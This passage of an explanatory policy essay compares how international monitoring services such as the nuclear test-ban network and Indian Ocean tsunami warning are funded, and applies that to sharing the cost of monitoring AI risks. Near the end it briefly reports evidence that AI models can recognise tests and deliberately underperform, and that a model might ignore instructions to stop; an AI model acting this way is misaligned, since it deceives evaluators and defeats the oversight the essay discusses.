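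### Monitoring the nuclear test ban

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, opened for signature in 1996, bans all nuclear explosions. It takes effect only when 44 named states have ratified it, and nine of them have not, including China, Russia and the United States. In the meantime, a preparatory commission in Vienna runs the treaty's monitoring system. The commission is usually called the CTBTO, after the organisation it is preparing to become.

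CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists 293 certified stations at the end of 2025, out of a planned 321. Some measure vibrations in the ground and the sea or very low sounds in the air, and others sample the air for radioactive particles and gases. The vibrations show that something exploded, but only radioactive material can prove that the explosion was nuclear. The arms control advocate Daryl Kimball told The Washington Times (2007) that a station at Yellowknife in northern Canada provided that proof after North Korea's test in October 2006.

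Unlike the Ice Patrol, the network that monitors the nuclear test ban looks for something that governments may go to great lengths to hide. *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (Lederer, 2026) reports that President Trump accused Russia and China in late 2025 of conducting tests, which both deny. Robert Floyd, who heads the CTBTO, says the network can detect even a relatively small nuclear weapons explosion anywhere in the world, according to AM 920 The Answer's *Head of organization overseeing nuclear test ban treaty issues warning*. Floyd has an interest in saying so, and the network might still miss very small tests. Its stations are spread over 89 countries, including some whose governments are under suspicion. China's newest station was certified in 2025.

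The budget for 2026 is $139.3 million, the same as for 2025, so inflation reduces what it can buy. Each signatory owes a percentage based on the scale the United Nations uses for its dues, which depends mainly on national income. The American share was 22% in 2016, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. A rich country therefore pays a lot whether or not a bomb test nearby is likely.

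By the end of 2024 the CTBTO had collected about 95% of that year's contributions in dollars and 93% of those in euros. A year later it had collected only 84% of the 2025 contributions in either currency, which left it roughly $22 million short. By then 104 of the 187 signatories had paid in full and 20, including the United States, had paid in part, according to CTBTO's *Status of Assessed Contributions* (2026). The other 63 had paid nothing. Most of them must owe very little, since just over half of the members had supplied most of the money. If the American share is the same percentage as in 2016, a full contribution would be about $31 million, so the United States alone could account for most of the gap.

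On 23 August 2026 the CTBTO listed 95 states as having paid that year's bill in full and 27, including China and Russia, as having paid in part. The United States had paid nothing. It was too early to call any of them defaulters, because many governments pay late in the year, and China and Russia had both paid in full by the end of 2025. China and Russia, which Trump accused of nuclear testing, have a better recent record of paying for the monitoring than the United States.

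A government that falls behind on its payments to the CTBTO can lose its vote. The United States lost its vote in May 2007, when it owed $38 million. Congress had approved $14 million, but the money did not reach Vienna in time, for reasons that were not explained. One American official said the CTBTO would also hire no Americans until the debt was paid. The United States continued to receive the monitoring data, and most of the political appointees working on the issue seemed unconcerned. Intelligence officials were more worried, because the CTBTO could put stations in countries where the United States had no access, such as China and Iran.

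Bills in the US Congress in 2017 would have ended American funding for everything except the monitoring network, which supplies the data. By contrast, the Government of Canada's *Grants and Contributions* describes Canada's yearly payment under the same obligation as legally binding and non-discretionary.

The United States covers what other governments fail to pay for the Ice Patrol. At the CTBTO it is the largest contributor but does not run the service, and its late payments affect the whole organisation. The body that monitors the ban on chemical weapons has the same problem. In November 2026 it was missing a quarter of its €83 million budget, largely because of American arrears, and might have to pause the destruction of banned munitions in Syria, according to *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026).

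The CTBTO does make late payment embarrassing, because at least once a week it updates a public list of which states have paid. This publicity did not prevent the drop in 2025. The Brussels Times' *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the European Union was still urging governments to settle their debts.

The organisation has also drawn on money beyond its members' regular dues. Member governments gave up $12.4 million of a surplus from 2022–23, and $9.9 million of that went towards keeping the stations running. Thirteen countries made voluntary contributions in 2025, in money or in kind, including the United States, which had not paid its dues in full that year.

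### Tsunami warning in the Indian Ocean

The tsunami of 26 December 2004 killed more than 230,000 people around the Indian Ocean, which had no regional warning system. The following year, delegates from 34 countries met in Mauritius and agreed to create one. Dawn reported that nine governments offered initial funding, including those of Finland, Belgium and Norway, which are far from the Indian Ocean.

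The tsunami warning system has no treaty comparable to SOLAS. An intergovernmental group under UNESCO's oceanographic commission coordinates the work, as UNESCO-IOC's *Structure* explains, but each country runs its own instruments and decides when to warn its own people. Australia, India and Indonesia operate centres that send forecasts to the others. Some of the sensors that monitor the nuclear test ban also help because they detect undersea earthquakes, and in 2025 the CTBTO signed tsunami warning agreements with Cuba and Peru.

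Each government pays for its own part, so there is no formula for sharing the cost. According to UNESCO-IOC, the group has encouraged members to make voluntary contributions to a special account for joint work. The UN's regional commission for Asia and the Pacific, ESCAP, set up a separate trust fund in 2005. ESCAP's *Tsunami Early Warning Systems in the Indian Ocean and Southeast Asia* (2009) acknowledges funding from the governments of Thailand, Sweden, Turkey and Nepal. India promised the fund $1 million in 2014, according to Scoop's *India & ESCAP join forces to strengthen early warning system*.

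Nobody sends out bills, so the system has no single budget and no government is behind on payments. This may make the system look healthier than it is. If a government stops maintaining a tide gauge, it breaks no payment rule, but its neighbours may get a later or less certain warning.

Countries can free ride on one another's earthquake and sea-level measurements, which cost little to share, but not on sirens and evacuation routes, which foreign governments are unlikely to maintain for them. A tsunami forecast from Jakarta or Hyderabad is of little use on a beach that has neither. A ship's captain, by contrast, can act on the Ice Patrol's bulletin with no further help from any government.

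### Which services get steady money

| Service | Operator | Who pays | Measure | Can non-payers be excluded? | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ice Patrol | U.S. Coast Guard | 17 governments on the 2007 list | Gross tonnage | Not in practice | Natural |
| Cape Spartel lighthouse | Foreign powers' representatives in Morocco | Up to 12 governments | Equal shares | No | Natural |
| North Atlantic air services | Iceland and Denmark | Airlines, with a remainder for 25 governments | Distance and crossings | Hardly, but the operators can identify and bill them | Other aircraft, and weather |
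| Test ban monitoring | CTBTO, with host countries | 187 governments owe a share | UN scale, mainly national income | They can lose their vote but keep the data | Made by states, including parties |
| Indian Ocean tsunami warning | National agencies | Each government for its own system, plus donors | None | Not in practice | Natural |

None of the five operators can easily cut off those who do not pay, so the ability to exclude them cannot explain why some services are better funded. Routine payment seems to matter more. Airlines pay their charges routinely, and the charges rise automatically after a shortfall. The Cape Spartel payments were probably too small for a finance ministry to bother cutting.

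It also helps if the operator wants the service for itself. The United States kept the Ice Patrol going through years of unpaid bills, and Indonesia would want to detect tsunamis even if no other country contributed. The CTBTO has no treasury of its own. But a national operator can also cut the service without owing anyone money. The Coast Guard flew no ice patrols in 2025, and a complete record of payments would not have shown this.

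It is less clear that governments pay a smaller share of what they owe when they create the hazard themselves. The test ban network collected 84% of its contributions in 2025, while foreign governments paid 79% of their Ice Patrol bills for 1977 to 1990. The comparison favors the Ice Patrol, because its figure includes payments made years late, while the network's figure counts only payments made by the end of the year in which they were due.

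Five cases are far too few to settle any of this. Suppose two of the five services have steady funding. A trait that has nothing to do with funding, and that each service is as likely to have as not, would still have a 1 in 16 chance of perfectly separating those two from the other three. Anyone who checked ten such traits would have almost an even chance of finding at least one that did. The services also differ in many ways. Airline charges may work because airlines are easy to bill, because $38 is tiny compared with the cost of an Atlantic flight, or because Iceland is a careful operator. All five services also lasted long enough to be written about, so the comparison leaves out schemes that collapsed early.

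Changes within a single service are better evidence, because most other things stay the same. The air traffic agreements kept the same operators and routes when airline charges began in 1974, so comparing unpaid bills before and after would show the effect of the charges fairly well. The Ice Patrol's formula changed in 2002, and a similar comparison would be possible if its recent payment records were public.

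## Sharing the cost of monitoring AI risks

As of late 2026, a UN panel and an international expert report summarise research on AI about once a year, government institutes test AI models, and public databases collect reports of harm. No system combines daily warnings with a cost shared by formula, as the Ice Patrol does. The cost of a more ambitious system would be easy to divide, but the evidence would be much harder to get, because the companies that build AI systems hold most of it, and nearly all the leading companies are in two rival countries.

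### Who watches now

| | What it observes | Whom it warns | Who pays | What the money depends on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | Published research | Governments | The UN's existing budget, three governments and a private fund | Donations |
| International AI Safety Report | Published research | Policymakers | Britain commissioned it and hosts its staff | British policy |
| Network of government institutes | AI models, by testing them | Mainly the members' own governments | Each government, for its own institute | National budgets |
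| OECD and MIT incident databases | Reports of harm from AI | Anyone who looks | Presumably the two hosts | The hosts' priorities |

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity and publish a yearly assessment of existing research. The founding resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), bars them from prescribing policy and limits their work to non-military AI. The Assembly gave the panel no budget, but told the UN secretariat to support it "within existing resources" and invited governments, companies and foundations to donate.

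In its first report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) thanked four donors without whom it could not have done its work: the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the private Omidyar Network Fund. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, object that the list gives no amounts or conditions. No donor has to give again, and the UN General Assembly may reconsider the panel's terms during the session that opens in September 2027.

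The panel has wide political support, but the United States, the country with the most AI, voted against it. The Assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, according to Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026). Paraguay cast the other vote against, while China and Russia voted in favour. The Inquirer quotes an American representative as saying that the United States would "not cede authority over AI to international bodies" open to influence by authoritarian governments. The panel has no authority over anyone, so the United States is presumably objecting to what might follow it.

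The International AI Safety Report is older and does similar work. Governments asked for it at a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in Britain. More than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition, and 29 countries each nominated an adviser (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). Britain commissioned the report, and the secretariat is in the British government's AI Security Institute (Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*). Britain's role is roughly that of the United States in the Ice Patrol, except that there is no treaty and Britain does not bill other states. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the report and co-chairs the UN panel.

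The government institutes are closer to an ice patrol because they make their own observations. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists ten members of their network: Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. China is not a member. Before its first meeting, in November 2024, the network announced the results of a joint test and more than $11 million for research on AI-generated content, according to NIST, the American standards agency. None of that money was for running a common service. The network has since dropped "AI Safety" from its name and made Britain its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

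Incident databases supply reports of AI incidents, much as passing ships once supplied the Hydrographic Office with reports of ice. The UN panel mentions two, one at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, and one at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). They have the same weakness as the old ice reports, because they depend on somebody noticing an incident and choosing to report it. European law will require companies to report serious incidents involving AI systems that it classes as high-risk.

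### Proposals for doing more

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement addressed to the US government. They thought AI might soon automate AI research, and that its abilities could then grow faster than anyone's capacity to understand or control it. Society might need more time, but competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and the tools for slowing down together do not exist. The signatories asked the government to support an international effort to develop those tools, building on existing work to monitor new models.

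The statement does not specify the tools or who would pay for them. They would almost have to include monitoring, because a company has little reason to honour an agreement to slow down if it can't tell whether its rivals are doing the same. One signatory, John Schulman of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted the companies to start designing such mechanisms before the government got involved.

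The signatories' reasoning also implies that warnings alone might not make AI companies slow down, even if an AI patrol were accurate, prompt and fully funded. A captain who heeds an ice warning protects the ship whatever other captains do, and usually loses little time. But an AI company that slows down after a warning may lose customers while its rivals go on creating the same danger.

Some governments want an inspector with more power. Linford (2026) reports in *Twenty nations ask the UN to referee the AI frontier* that twenty countries and the European Union asked the UN in September 2026 for a watchdog that could verify compliance. Neither the United States nor China joined the request, and OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, was promoting an American-led set of rules instead.

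Others would put independent evaluators inside the companies. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), a letter with more than 100 signatories, calls on all leading developers to do this. The letter argues that evaluators need full editorial control to be credible, and must be open about their methods and the access they had. No AI company should own them or give them other significant business, and their pay must not depend on what they find. These conditions would still allow a company to pay a fixed fee for its own evaluation. A common fund would end that direct payment too, which is perhaps the best reason to share the cost of evaluations even though the companies could easily afford them.

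Tucker and colleagues make a similar argument about governments. They want donors to the UN panel to pay into a pool, or to ring-fence their contributions, so that nobody can link one government's money to particular findings. A formula like the Ice Patrol's would go further, because contributors would not choose the amounts either. IAPS's *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* gives continuity as the main reason to pool money. Joint funding could pay for a permanent secretariat and help members with few resources take part in working groups.

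These proposals treat knowledge about AI risks as close to a public good, although it is much easier to put a test report behind a password than to hide a radio broadcast. Excluding countries that don't pay would still be a poor idea. Criminals who use AI to break into computers can attack a paying country through machines in a country that missed the warning, so it is in the paying countries' own interest to warn everyone. They have less reason to do so for icebergs, because an unwarned ship mostly endangers itself.

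### What could replace tonnage

The UN panel draws on the testing of drugs and aircraft, and Tucker and colleagues draw on the international panel on climate science. None of these proposals uses the Ice Patrol as its model, so the comparison that follows does not come from them.

The obvious substitute for gross tonnage is computing power. The most capable models need huge numbers of specialised chips, which fill large data centres and are harder to overlook than software. The formula would be:

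contribution = yearly cost × (computing power in the country ÷ computing power in all countries)

The UN panel gives shares for the world's 500 largest known AI computing clusters in 2025. It also counts the notable AI models that each country's institutions produced that year, another possible measure.

| Measure, 2025 | United States | China | All other countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | 75% | 15% | 10% |
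| Notable models | 59 (55%) | 35 (33%) | 13 (12%) |

If the service cost $100 million a year, each percentage point would be worth $1 million. This hypothetical budget is of the same order as the test ban network's $139.3 million for 2026. China would owe $15 million and the United States $75 million if shares were set by computing power, or $33 million and $55 million if they were set by models. Each country would probably argue, on grounds of principle, for the measure under which it owed less.

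The next table applies each of the Ice Patrol's two tonnage rules to computing power instead of tonnage, and shows what would happen if a large country stayed out. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

| Who stays out | Contributors' computing power only (1956 rule) | All computing power (2002 rule) |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | US 75, China 15, others 10 | US 75, China 15, others 10 |
| China | US 88, others 12 | US 75, others 10, unpaid 15 |
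| United States | China 60, others 40 | China 15, others 10, unpaid 75 |
| Both | Others 100 | Others 10, unpaid 90 |

The last row applies to the governments that asked for a UN watchdog. Even if every country except the United States and China joined them, the present Ice Patrol rule would raise only a tenth of the cost. The Ice Patrol can operate despite a shortfall because the United States runs the service and covers the rest. An AI service without the United States would have no such backer, so it would need either the older rule, under which members pay the full cost, or a different measure.

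Computing power has some of the same faults as tonnage. The panel's figures show where the machines are, but their owners and users may be elsewhere. An American company could train a model in a data centre abroad, much as a Greek owner can register a ship in Liberia. The figures also include only the clusters researchers know about. Customs officers see every ship that enters port, but a government could keep a military computing centre secret, and a charge would give it another, lesser reason to do so.

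Revenue would be easier for accountants to check, but some large companies sell AI as part of other products and could dispute how much of the price was for AI. The number of users would be a closer measure of benefit. More than a billion people use conversational AI each week, according to the panel. But some models are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them, and their producers cannot see how people use them. A count of users would therefore favour countries that rely on such models.

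These measures also rest on different ideas of who ought to pay. Tonnage roughly represents what a country could lose to an iceberg, since there is no one to charge for producing icebergs. Computing power represents a country's part in producing the hazard, which can differ greatly from its exposure to it. The panel considers developing countries especially vulnerable to the misuse of AI because they are less able to cope with it, yet they have hardly any of the computing power. If shares were based on computing power, they would get the warnings almost free, which seems fair, but they might have little influence if the countries that paid also decided what to look for.

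Governments could also charge the companies directly, as Iceland charges airlines. The private sector produced 91% of the notable models of 2025. Raising $100 million through a flat charge on each of that year's 107 notable models would require about $935,000 per model. The charge could reach developers whose governments had not joined an agreement, as long as countries where they did business were willing to collect it. The dispute would then be over which models count as "notable", a term that researchers chose for keeping statistics and that companies would have reason to contest if it determined what they owed.

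### One operator for rival countries

Britain already does much of what a managing government would do, but it depends on American companies for many of the models it most needs to test. In 2026 the US government asked those companies to withhold new models from Britain's AI Security Institute. *Britain's AI testers return as calls for oversight widen* (Linford, 2026) summarises press reports that the US government had dropped the request by October. Doubling the institute's budget would not have restored its access to the models.

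The treaty gives other governments 18 months' notice if the United States stops running the Ice Patrol. Nothing comparable protects access to AI models. In June 2026 an American export control order forced the developer Anthropic to disable two models worldwide, and the government reversed course 18 days later, as Tucker and colleagues recount. A foreign institute halfway through testing either model would have had to stop.

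The United States would have better access as the operator, but other countries would have less reason to trust it. An American agency that found a dangerous flaw in an American model might want to protect the company, or keep the flaw secret so that American intelligence services could use it. China would face the same suspicion if it were the operator. The United States warned even its rivals' ships about icebergs for most of the past century because it had nothing to gain by hiding them.

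Monitoring AI risks might work better with two operators than with one. The United States and Canada take turns issuing the ice warning, and each could notice if the other's chart looked wrong. Similarly, American and Chinese institutes could each test the other country's released models by an agreed method and publish the results, so neither would have to take the other's word. *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that AI was a major subject when Xi Jinping visited the White House in September 2026. Agreeing on a test would be a smaller step than agreeing to inspections, but talks between presidents are still a long way from an agreed test.

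### Can the warnings be public?

An ice warning can go to everyone because nobody can use an iceberg's position to harm a ship. Some AI warnings are just as safe to publish. A bulletin might report that a new kind of fraud using cloned voices is spreading, or that a certain model sometimes ignores instructions to stop. Banks and users could then take precautions, and criminals would learn little new.

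Other warnings could do harm if they were published immediately. Dawn Song, who works on AI research at Meta, wrote in a comment on *Pacing the Frontier* that AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, can now find and exploit weaknesses in real software. Publishing a list of those weaknesses would help attackers until the software's makers had repaired them. A monitor would have to tell the makers first and the public later, so for a time it would run both an open service and a secret one. The members would then have to decide which governments got the early warning, and China and the United States would each have good reason to object to the other getting it.

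Many of those warned of an AI risk could also do little about it, whereas a ship's captain warned of ice can plot its position and steer around it. The UN panel believes that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models, and it cites a UN estimate that 118 countries take no part in the main discussions of AI governance. A warning that a model can help design a pathogen is of limited use to a health ministry that has nobody able to judge it. Some of the shared money might therefore have to pay for training people to use the warnings.

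Monitoring also has to keep pace with AI development. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading AI systems could complete doubled every four to seven months. At that rate, the length would grow to between 3.3 and 8 times its starting value in a year, so an annual report would be badly out of date before the next one appeared. The panel plans shorter briefs between annual reports, and the next annual report is due in time for a UN meeting in May 2027, according to its *Preliminary Report* page.

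### Icebergs do not hide

The comparison is weakest on access to evidence. Radar can detect an iceberg regardless of who benefits from finding it. AI developers, however, know far more about their models than outsiders do, and they design most of the safety tests themselves. The UN panel points out that, apart from some disclosures required by law, government experts mainly see the results that developers choose to share. Reporting a dangerous result can also hurt a company, which may have to delay a product, face lawsuits, or show competitors what its model can do.

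The panel describes evidence that some AI models can recognise when they are being tested, and warns that they could then deliberately perform worse in a test for dangerous abilities. Satellite analysts can mistake waves for icebergs, but icebergs do not change in response to being observed. More testing does not necessarily solve this problem, because a model that recognises one test may also recognise others.

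AI risk also has no standard measure comparable to an iceberg's length. The Ice Patrol can define a small iceberg as 15 to 60 metres long, and a Canadian crew will measure it the same way. According to the AI Security Institute, the institutes' network was still trying to build a consensus on testing in 2025. The network finished its first guidance on best practice only in July 2026. Companies set their own thresholds for how dangerous a model must be before they restrict it, and no outsider routinely checks them.

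Standard tests of ability, known as benchmarks, are little help in measuring the danger from AI. According to the panel's July report, the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many academic subjects, rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. In the same report, the best models score around 95% on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level scientific reasoning, up from 36% in 2023. These scores are good evidence of rapid progress, but a high-scoring model with strong safeguards may do less harm than a weaker model without them.

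States can share costs without a formula that measures danger, since the Ice Patrol's formula uses tonnage, which doesn't measure the danger from ice. But without an agreed measure of danger, an AI monitor would have nothing like the iceberg limit to publish as a warning, and governments would argue over each finding separately. The panel would like independent testing of the kind that drugs and aircraft undergo. Regulators in those industries can keep a product off the market until its maker provides the evidence, so the comparison supports a licensing system at least as much as shared monitoring.

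### What needs less trust

A monitor that only pooled incident reports and repeated published tests would avoid many of these difficulties. An incident usually leaves evidence outside the company, with a victim, a bank, a hospital or a security firm. Anyone who doubts a published test can repeat it on the same model if the model is publicly available and the testers have described their method. Neither activity requires a government to let foreign inspectors into its data centres.

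Pooling reports would also help to show how many incidents no database had recorded. Suppose one database lists 100 serious incidents and another lists 80, with 40 in both. The first lists half of the second's incidents, so if the two collect their reports independently, it probably lists about half of all serious incidents. The true total would then be around 200, of which 60 are in neither database. If both databases draw on the same newspapers, they will overlap more and the estimate will be too low. The panel finds that evidence about AI's effects comes mainly from rich, English-speaking countries, so the gaps are likely to be largest elsewhere.

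Companies might accept this kind of scrutiny more readily than inspection. Hiscott and Hendrycks report that Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed in 2026 to stress-test each other's public models. Each would have revealed fairly little, since anybody can already use a public model. But the two companies did not conclude the agreement, which is a reason not to expect too much from goodwill between rivals.

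The method has two serious weaknesses. It covers only models that outsiders can use, but developers have begun holding back models that exceed their own danger thresholds, and these may be the ones that most need watching. Incident reports also arrive after something has gone wrong. A ship that reports an iceberg has usually avoided it, and the report protects the next ship. An AI incident report is almost as useful if the harm is a common fraud that criminals will try again, but much less useful if the first serious accident is a catastrophe. Reports of near misses would help, but often only the company knows about them, so the monitor would again need either a legal duty on companies to report or a good deal of trust.

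Such a service would at least be cheap. It would need people to check reports, run tests and publish the results. Similar work at the Ice Patrol, excluding the flights, cost about $1.2 million in 1995. Testing AI models takes scarcer skills and expensive computing, so the service might cost more, say $5 million a year. If countries paid in proportion to their computing power, all those other than the United States and China would owe a total of $500,000. If both of the big countries refused to pay, the others could cover the whole $5 million themselves.
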